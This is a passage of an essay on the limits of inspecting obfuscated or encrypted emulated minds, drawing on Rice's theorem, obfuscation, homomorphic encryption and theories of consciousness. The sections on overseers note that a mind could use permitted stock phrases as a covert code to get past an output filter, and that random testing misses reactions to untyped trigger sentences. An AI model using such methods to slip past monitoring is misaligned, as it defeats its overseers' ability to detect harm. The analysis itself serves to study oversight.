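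Rice's theorem is the best-known limit on inspection. Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, call a property of programs *semantic* if it depends only on the function a program computes, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Henry Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral thesis that no procedure can decide a non-trivial semantic property for every Turing machine.

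No inspector can always tell whether a program would ever threaten anyone. For any program M, we can build a new program that runs M without showing its output and then, if M stops, threatens whoever is there. The new program makes a threat if and only if M stops, so an inspector who could always detect threats could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for other semantic properties with small changes.

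*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) considers whether it is possible to decide if a given function is one that an "intelligent moral machine" computes. It points out that Rice's theorem doesn't rule out deciding particular cases. An overseer has only one emulated person to check, and a proof that she never makes threats may exist, although it could be very hard to find.

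A designer can also build a program so that the proof is easy. Suppose the last step of her program can output only one of ten stock phrases, none of which contains a threat. Anyone who reads that step can be certain that she will never type a threat, without understanding the rest of her. But this method works only for properties one can check in the output itself. She could still use the ten phrases as a code to spell out the diary over many replies.

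### Does reading the code help?

Rice's theorem concerns Turing machines, which may run forever. Chapman and Williams note that one can always decide a semantic property of a circuit by writing out its complete table of outputs, so the question is how much work the decision takes. Some non-trivial semantic properties are easy to decide, so Rice's theorem does not carry over to circuits with "infeasible" in place of "undecidable". For example, anyone can run the mind once to check whether it answers a particular greeting with "hello".

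Barak and colleagues therefore proposed the conjecture about circuits mentioned earlier, which later papers call the *Black-Box Hypothesis*. According to the hypothesis, if an efficient algorithm can decide a semantic property for every circuit by reading its code, another efficient algorithm can decide it just by running the circuit, given an upper limit on the circuit's size.

The existence of a virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscator would have proved this. An inspector that is right about every circuit is also right about the obfuscated version, which computes the same function. But from the obfuscated version, the inspector could learn only what anyone could learn by choosing inputs and observing the outputs.

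The hypothesis fails for *promise problems*, in which the inspector only has to be right about programs from a specified set. If one-way functions exist, the programs H are a counterexample, because an inspector can recover the hidden string g from their code but a stranger can't learn it from outside.

Without the promise, the inspector would also have to recognise circuits that behave like H on most inputs but not all. They could recover what looks like H's source code, but would then have to check that the circuit agrees with that code on every input, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that.

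Proving the hypothesis would also prove that P is not equal to NP, as Impagliazzo and colleagues explain. Someone who can only run a circuit needs around 2^n queries to find out whether any of its 2^n inputs makes it output 1. If the hypothesis is true, no efficient inspector can tell from the code either. Such a proof still looks distant. In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems. In *Podcast about the Topic*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) noted that a proof of P ≠ NP was not among them, though he was sure it had been attempted.

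Impagliazzo and colleagues also give evidence that the hypothesis would be hard to disprove. Consider the question whether a circuit outputs 1 on an odd number of inputs, and suppose an efficient inspector could answer it from the code. We could then use the inspector to test whether some circuit C ever outputs 1:

1. Apply a known randomised method to C. If C never outputs 1, neither does the new circuit. Otherwise the new circuit has a reasonable chance of outputting 1 on exactly one input.
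2. Take another circuit and flip its output wherever the new circuit outputs 1.
3. Ask the inspector about the second circuit before and after the change. If the answers differ, C outputs 1 somewhere.

The argument extends to any property that is very sensitive for some function with a fairly small circuit, meaning that changing any one of exponentially many rows in the function's table changes whether it has the property. An efficient inspector for such a property could be used to test general circuits for satisfiability in much less than exponential time, given some precomputed help for each input length. This would contradict a strong form of the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which states that satisfiability takes exponential time even when each condition in a formula involves only three variables.

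That hypothesis may be false. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had refuted it. OpenAI had checked the proof with the Lean proof checker, but nobody outside the company had validated it, and a group including Impagliazzo and Williams was to examine it. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a separate refutation hours later, and that the algorithms in the two refutations are not useful in practice.

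If these proofs hold up, they weaken the evidence from 2017, because its conclusion no longer contradicts something most experts believe. But OpenAI's algorithm works on formulas with a fixed number of variables per condition, so a fast test for general circuits would still be new.

Chapman and Williams call the original hypothesis a major open problem, but they prove it for much weaker inspectors, namely circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates. Such an inspector can't decide any non-trivial semantic property of general circuits, even if its size grows somewhat faster than any polynomial.

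The proof uses a function f that these inspectors can't compute and two programs, only one of which has the property. For example, one program might emulate a person who would make threats, and the other a person who never would. For any y, we can build a program that computes f(y) and then runs one emulation or the other, depending on the result. An inspector that could tell from the code whether this program ever makes threats could therefore compute f(y).

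Real overseers have ordinary computers, so this result doesn't limit them. But the construction shows how a program can be hard to inspect even if nobody has obfuscated it. If a mind's behaviour depends on a difficult calculation, predicting that behaviour can be at least as hard as doing the calculation.

### What this offers a person and an overseer

A person who wants private thoughts can't rely on a general promise that her code will reveal no more than she says, because VBB obfuscation fails for some programs. iO is guaranteed to hide thoughts that never affect anything she says, and memories that she locks with a random passphrase and doesn't otherwise use. Her best protection for other memories is that the holder can't find a conversation that would bring them out.

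Even the guarantees she has depend on assumptions that someone may disprove. Aaronson reports, citing unnamed sources, that AI companies have begun investigating whether their newest internal models can break important cryptographic methods.

Because of Rice's theorem, an overseer should not expect a tool that can check every mind, but the theorem is no reason to stop checking particular ones. If someone found an efficient inspector that was right about every circuit, obfuscation could not defeat it, because an obfuscated mind is another circuit with the same function. Obfuscation defeats only methods that depend on how the program is written, such as looking for the part of an emulated brain that is active when the emulated person is angry.

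The overseer can also test her. If she makes no threats in 3,000 conversations chosen at random from the kind she normally has, they can be 95% confident that she makes threats in fewer than one in a thousand such conversations. Obfuscation doesn't affect this test, but the test wouldn't detect a reaction to one particular sentence that nobody typed.

She and the overseer could also agree on a filter for her replies. If the overseer controls her only connection to other people, the overseer can run the filter there without looking at her code. If she runs on other people's machines, the filter has to be inside the obfuscated program, where the overseer can't see it.

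*Zero-knowledge proofs* can solve this problem in principle. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, if secure encryption exists, anyone with an efficiently checkable proof of a statement can convince someone else that it is true without revealing anything more. Here the statement would be that the obfuscated code came from running the obfuscator on a program that ends with the agreed filter. The proof would be her original code and the obfuscator's coin tosses, and she or someone she trusts could use it to convince the overseer without revealing it. The overseer would then know that every reply passes through the filter, but learn nothing else about her beyond what the obfuscated code already reveals. Nobody knows how to write a filter that blocks every threat, though it is easy to write one that blocks a list of forbidden words.

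## Is a mind still there if nobody can read it?

If the only key to an encrypted mind is lost, nobody can read anything she thinks or writes. People can see only a computer turning random-looking numbers into other random-looking numbers. Is she still thinking?

In a 2014 talk, *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson asked whether a simulation of your brain would still produce your consciousness if it ran under fully homomorphic encryption and the only copy of the decryption key were in another galaxy. Later writers credit him with the thought experiment, which he attributes to his former student Andy Drucker.

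Aaronson explores one possible answer, though he says he doesn't know whether it's correct. On this view, a conscious system has to keep irreversibly amplifying microscopic fluctuations into large-scale records. A brain may do this. An ordinary computer has what he calls a "clean digital abstraction layer", meaning that one can copy everything that matters for its behaviour without disturbing it. The encrypted simulation might then not be conscious, because any fluctuations it amplified would be in the hardware, outside the encryption. But an unencrypted emulation on the same computer wouldn't be conscious either. Since a holder can copy a program exactly, it seems no mind with a holder would be conscious, whether or not anyone could read it. Anyone who thinks an emulated person can be conscious therefore needs a different answer.

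### Ten steps to a mind that physics does not reveal

In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, Jessica Taylor (2025) argues that an encrypted mind would probably stay conscious even if somebody destroyed the key, and draws a surprising conclusion about physics. A critic can reject any of ten steps in her argument.

| Step | Claim | Who can reject it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A finished physics could describe every possible physical state of the universe | Sceptics about physics, and some religious believers |
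| 2 | Minds have states, such as beliefs | Eliminativists, who deny that mental states exist |
| 3 | A single reality determines both the physical and the mental facts | Anyone who doubts that there is such a reality |
| 4 | Each physical state goes with exactly one mental state | Dualists who think that something non-physical influences the mind |
| 5 | A digital computer running the right program can be conscious | Those who think that only organic matter can be, or that brains do things no computer can |
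| 6 | FHE can withstand every computer that physics allows | Those who expect a fast attack to exist |
| 7 | A conscious program stays conscious under FHE if the key is nearby | Those who accept digital minds but not encrypted ones |
| 8 | Moving the key away changes nothing | Those who think consciousness can stop or fade as the key moves away |
| 9 | Destroying a distant key changes nothing | Those who think consciousness can depend on distant events that make no physical difference to it |
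| 10 | The encrypted mind knows things that nobody can efficiently work out from the physical state | Those who think mental states depend directly on the distant past, or who doubt that she really knows anything |

Taylor's argument uses P, M and R for the sets of possible physical states, mental states and states of reality. Reality may include more than physics, such as a computer outside our universe that simulates it. A function f gives the physical state for each state of reality, and g gives the mental state. By step 4, there is also a function h that maps the physical state to the mental state, so h(f(r)) = g(r) for every r in R. She doesn't assume that anyone can compute h quickly.

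Taylor gives three reasons for step 5. First, if no computer could reproduce human behaviour, physics would have to contain processes that no computer could simulate, which she doubts. Second, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that if somebody gradually replaced a brain with a simulation that behaved the same way but wasn't conscious, consciousness would have to fade or vanish without any change in behaviour. Third, anyone who knew that programs can't be conscious would also know that we don't live in a computer simulation, which seems too much to learn from the philosophy of mind.

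The argument depends mostly on step 7. While the key is next to the computer, the encryption hides nothing in practice. Taylor compares this to running a program inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. She imagines a company that encrypts its emulated workers so that nobody has to experience the work, then decrypts the results. The results could include papers about consciousness, and she doubts the company could get those without any consciousness along the way. Resch (2017) described a similar case on a mailing list. You hand somebody your encrypted brain state, they compute a year of its activity, and you decrypt what they return. If nobody was conscious during the computation, you now have a brain state with a year of memories that nobody lived through.

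A huge lookup table would produce correct results too, so correct results alone don't show that a mind is present. But fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) also preserves the intermediate steps. According to *Representation biases* (2025), a paper on what researchers can learn from the internal representations of brains and neural networks, each step of an encrypted computation produces an encrypted version of what the original computation contained at that step. An encrypted brain therefore goes through the same sequence of states as the unencrypted one, in a different code.

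In steps 8 and 9, Taylor moves the key away one centimetre at a time until it is a light-year off, and then destroys it. If this ended the mind's consciousness, either a single centimetre would have ended it or it would have faded with distance, though the mind's behaviour never changed. Destroying the key can't physically affect the mind for a year. If somebody later guessed the key, the mind's consciousness would presumably have to return.

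The way FHE works supports step 9. Destroying the key doesn't destroy the information in it, because an encrypted copy remains for bootstrapping, the step that keeps errors small. Someone with unlimited time could try every possible key until one fitted, so losing the key only increases how long it would take to read her.

If all this is right, the emulated person knows her passphrase, but someone who knew the complete physical state of the computer could not work out the passphrase in any reasonable time. Taylor concludes that nobody can compute h efficiently, even with a quantum computer. A complete record of the past would contain the key, but Taylor thinks a mind can't depend directly on the distant past, and that the encrypted state could in principle have come about at random, without any original key.

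### Does reality contain more than physics?

Taylor then supposes that somebody knows everything about reality and can use any computer that reality allows. Could they efficiently work out what the encrypted mind believes? She sees three options:

- Path A: They could not. The mind would then go beyond reality itself. Taylor finds this the least intuitive option, because producing the experience seems to take an extra computation that happens nowhere.
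- Path B: They could, because reality has more computing power than physics. In Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulated universe made of square cells, creatures might encrypt their messages with RSA. We could read those messages with a quantum computer, which their universe doesn't offer.
- Path C: They could, even with only the computing power of physics, because reality contains information that a physical description leaves out, such as facts about high-level patterns.

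Taylor leans towards B or C, either of which would make strict physicalism false, but she says she doesn't know what to think. She wonders why, on path B, we would find ourselves in a universe with only quantum computing.

Several readers preferred path A. J Bostock saw no reason why someone who knew the physical state of a brain should be able to compute its contents efficiently. Another reader, replying to Taylor's post, used a rainbow to object to step 10. The air and the light determine what an observer sees, and calculating that from every particle may be infeasible, yet nobody concludes that rainbows go beyond physics. Taylor answered that such calculations aren't clearly hard in the cryptographic sense. Reconstructing a small animal from a scan of its cells would be laborious, but nobody has shown that it would take more than polynomial time.

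This explains why encryption makes a clearer example than a rainbow, but path A is strange only if having an experience requires something to compute h. Taylor defends that idea with the speed prior, a rule that favours hypotheses on which our observations take less computing to produce. She reasons that if a hard computation produces somebody's experiences, it should be happening somewhere. But the hard part is decrypting the emulated person, who can think without being decrypted. The computer runs the person's thoughts in encrypted form, with a large but polynomial slowdown. One commenter similarly argued that a brain has its own computing power and shouldn't need more to make its experiences real. Path A then means that some facts are easy to produce and hard to read, which is already true of a passphrase stored as f(passphrase).

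### Joining the encrypted mind

Another commenter proposed a way around the encryption. Anyone with the public key can encrypt new data, so an observer could encrypt a copy of themselves under the same key as the mind and let the copy examine the mind's thoughts from inside the encryption. If there were N minds with N different keys, the observer would need N nested layers of encryption.

Daniel Gottesman had already suggested a similar case, which Aaronson describes in *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key, but can't decrypt them. She uploads her brain to a computer, encrypts the upload, and runs it together with the emails. If the encrypted Alice is conscious, she reads the emails in plain text. But getting their contents out would take as long as breaking the encryption.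 Somebody could run the computation backwards to restore the original Alice, but she would forget what she had read.

The holder of the emulated person could use the same trick to have a copy of themselves read her diary, but only the copy would learn what it says. An outside observer still couldn't determine what is in her mind, and there would now be a second mind whose thoughts nobody outside can read. The commenter also found that in some schemes, the data needed to keep an encrypted computation running may not be enough to derive the public key, in which case the observer couldn't put a copy inside at all.

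Aaronson presents Gottesman's case as a reductio of the idea that such experiences show that physics allows faster computation, because an outside observer sees an ordinary computer doing an ordinary calculation. A reader asked what would happen if we encrypted everybody who wanted to know the answer, so that Alice could tell them. Aaronson replied that this perhaps depends on whether we believe consciousness exists inside the encryption.

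Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on the same post, argued that Alice would have no experiences there unless she knew the key. On Kosoy's account, the universe runs a program only if physical history would have been different had the program produced different outputs. Alice has to judge this using her own model of the world, so whether a program is running depends on what somebody can predict. Without the key, she can't predict how a different output would change the encrypted numbers, so she should not expect to experience anything.

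### Can one computation be two minds?

Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, use encryption to argue against the assumption that a program which behaves exactly like a person also has that person's experiences. They simplify Gentry's toy scheme, encrypting a bit x as x + pq, where the key p is a prime number and q is a non-zero whole number, and decrypting by taking the remainder after division by p. The same number can then decrypt to different bits under different keys:

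| Encrypted bit | Decrypted with key 3 | Decrypted with key 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

With such numbers, a single encrypted file can decrypt to a video of someone asking "What is your name?" with one key and a video of a cat playing with yarn with the other. The same program computes on the file in both cases. In Wegloop and Vach's worked example, a small circuit turns nine encrypted bits into −1,223,600,000. This decrypts to 1 with key 3 and to 0 with key 5, and each result is the correct output for the input bits decrypted with the same key.

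Suppose we run a simulated person on the ambiguous file. With the first key, the whole procedure behaves like somebody hearing a question, and with the second, like somebody watching a cat. If behaviour determines experience, the two experiences should differ. But the encrypted computation in the middle is identical, so if experience depends only on that computation, the experiences would have to be the same, which is a contradiction. If experience also depends on how somebody prepared the file, we could not tell which experience to expect, because the same file could have come from a random number generator. Wegloop and Vach conclude that nobody can simulate a particular person's conscious experience.

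They consider whether the computation produces both experiences. They object that if a computation produces every experience we can interpret it as simulating, many physical processes will produce all kinds of experiences. For example, in a shaken box of sand we can pick out grains whose positions happen to match the input and output of a simulation.

But the ambiguous file gives us a good reason to count exactly two experiences. When a computer adds and multiplies these numbers, their remainders after division by 3 and by 5 change independently, so it is carrying out two computations at once. Both are there because whoever prepared the file put two bits into each number. Two minds on one computer need not be any more contradictory than two programs. Wegloop and Vach point out that their setup could simulate two video calls with the number of evaluations normally needed for one.

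A third key, 7, doesn't reveal a third mind, because dividing 10, 6 and 16 by 7 leaves remainders of 3, 6 and 2, and a bit can only be 0 or 1. Taylor notes in a reply that almost all short keys should decrypt to noise, because there are too few of them to produce many meaningful messages. For example, a text of 1,000 characters takes up 8,000 bits. If English carries about one bit per character, only around 2^1000 of the 2^8000 possible strings are plausible texts. If wrong keys produce random-looking strings, the chance that any of the 2^128 possible 128-bit keys yields a second plausible text is at most 2^128 × 2^−7000, or 2^−6872. Turning an arbitrary file into any chosen message would take a key about as long as the message.

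An emulation encrypted in the normal way almost certainly has only one meaningful decryption. Wegloop and Vach acknowledge that their scheme isn't necessarily secure. In a scheme with bootstrapping, a second key would also have to fit the encrypted copy of the first, which makes a second meaningful decryption harder to arrange.

### When does a physical process run a program?

The box of sand belongs to an older debate. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam claimed that every ordinary physical system implements every *finite-state automaton*, a machine with a finite list of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains the argument with a rock. Let s₁ to s₇ be the rock's physical states in each of the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. If we define A as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆",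 the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA. We could get any other sequence by changing the definitions. Shagrir, in *computation implementation cognition*, cites John Searle's similar claim that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar.

Chalmers replies that going through the right sequence once isn't enough. A system that implements the automaton must move from A to B however it got into A, and even if its surroundings were slightly different. It must also be a system that would have followed the rules from states it never entered. But he shows that this requirement is too weak for automata without input. Any system that contains a clock, which reliably moves through a series of states, and a dial, which stays where somebody sets it, meets the requirement for every such automaton. His own account therefore uses automata whose state consists of many separate parts.

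Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered with a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argued that, over a limited time, every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton executing a program. If what a system would have done in other circumstances makes no difference to consciousness, as his title suggests, going through that sequence may be enough to make a rock conscious.

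An encrypted mind meets Chalmers's requirement, but a rock doesn't. Each encrypted state can stand for the state it decrypts to. If somebody replaces an encrypted 0 with an encrypted 1, the computer then computes what the emulated brain would have done with a 1. The same is true of states that never come up. In simple schemes, each bit of the brain's state has its own encrypted number, so the encrypted state also has separate parts. The requirement doesn't depend on whether anyone knows how to decrypt the state.

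In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson gives a different reply to the claim that ordinary objects compute everything. His example is a waterfall, which turns each of n possible starting states into a different final state. For any rearrangement σ of the numbers from 1 to n, we can label the starting states 1 to n and the final state that follows state i as σ(i). The waterfall then computes σ, which might represent a program for playing chess.

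Aaronson argues that to use the waterfall to play chess, we would need a quick way to turn a chess position into a starting state and another to turn the final state into a good move. He conjectures that any program that consults the waterfall could play equally well without it, because the translation would already do the computation needed to choose the move. He argues that calling two computations equivalent is meaningful only if the translation between them is too weak to solve the problem by itself.

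Someone with the key can get real answers from an encrypted mind by encrypting a question, letting the computer run, and decrypting the reply. Encrypting and decrypting take only a little arithmetic for each bit, however large the brain is. A device that could only encrypt and decrypt couldn't work out the mind's replies, so the encrypted computation must be doing the thinking. Someone who holds the code but not the key can encrypt questions but can't read the answers, so the computer is no more use to them than the waterfall.

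For an encrypted mind, unlike a waterfall, it matters whether a quick translation only has to exist or somebody has to be able to find it. If it only has to exist, the encrypted mind passes the test even after the key is gone. If somebody has to be able to find it, she passes when a friend with the key applies the test and fails, at the same moment, when the holder of her code does. This second version depends on the observer, which Aaronson wanted his criterion to avoid.

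The first version has to require that the translation be short compared with the conversation it produces, because for any single conversation there is a translation that contains all the replies and ignores the waterfall. Adele Lopez made a similar suggestion in reply to Taylor, to take into account how complex a mapping from physical to mental states is to describe. A key of a few thousand bits can decrypt a lifetime of conversation, but getting the same conversation out of a waterfall would take a translation that either contained most of it or itself emulated the person. This seems to be the best reason to think the encrypted mind is there and the one in the waterfall isn't.

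### Tests that look inside

An obfuscated mind can tell anyone who runs her that she is conscious, but they may want to check how she works before they believe her. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends a standard of this kind, under which consciousness depends on whether a system has the right internal causal organisation, including how it would respond to interventions. On this account, a simulation can be conscious, but a device that only reproduces outward behaviour may not be.

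*Integrated information theory* (IIT) also looks at internal structure. It assigns each system a number, Φ, that measures how much its parts influence one another as a single whole. Functionalism treats two networks alike if they compute the same function, but according to *A Non-equilibrium Thermodynamic Framework of Consciousness* (2020), IIT predicts that one with feedback and a non-zero Φ is conscious and a feed-forward one with Φ = 0 is not.

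In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned this difference into an objection, the *unfolding argument*. Hanson and Walker (2020) explain in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* that one can remove the feedback from a conscious system without changing its input-output behaviour. One way is to copy the network for each moment and connect each copy to the next instead of back to itself. The two systems give the same answers in every experiment, even when asked what they experience, but according to the theory only one of them is conscious, so no experiment that relies on their behaviour can show whether the theory is right.

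Advocates of IIT can respond that they start from what each of us knows about our own experience. Michael Herzog, Aaron Schurger and Doerig argued in 2021 that this starting point doesn't rescue such theories. The emulated person's circuit has no loops and takes the whole conversation as input, so it is already an unfolded program.

Somebody who has the code of both systems can still see which one has feedback. iO hides even that kind of difference, at least when it is in the program's structure, though this is an inference from the definition of iO. Suppose a theory requires a central workspace that makes information available to many other parts of a mind. Let C₁ be a version of the emulated person with such a workspace, and C₂ a version without it that gives the same replies in every conversation. Pad them to the same size and obfuscate both. Let T be any efficient test that takes a program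 and outputs 1 for "conscious". T may run the program, edit its gates and watch what changes. Since iO makes the two obfuscated programs indistinguishable, T must output 1 almost equally often for both.

If the theory is about the original programs, the test is wrong about at least one of them roughly half the time or more. For example, if T outputs "conscious" with probability 0.9 for both, it is wrong about C₂ 90% of the time.

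The theory might instead apply to the obfuscated program that is actually running. T could then be right in both cases, but any structure that an efficient test can recognise must appear as often in the obfuscated C₂ as in the obfuscated C₁. Obfuscation could therefore destroy a mind's consciousness, or create consciousness where there was none. Or the workspace might survive in a scrambled form, as a brain's states do under FHE, but then no efficient test can find it.

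This doesn't affect IIT in the same way, because IIT's verdict depends on the causal structure of the physical machine. The verdict would probably be the same for two obfuscated programs running on the same computer.

iO hides any pain that doesn't change her replies, for the same reason it hides an inert memory. A zero-knowledge proof could convince the holder that the obfuscated program was made from a version containing whatever produces the pain, but the holder would still have to decide whether the original program's structure matters.

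Tests that inspect structure can still work on brains and unobfuscated programs. *Representation biases* uses fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) to show how far a system's representations can differ from what it computes, but suggests that the resources needed to compute this way may help explain why brains and neural networks tend to represent things more simply.
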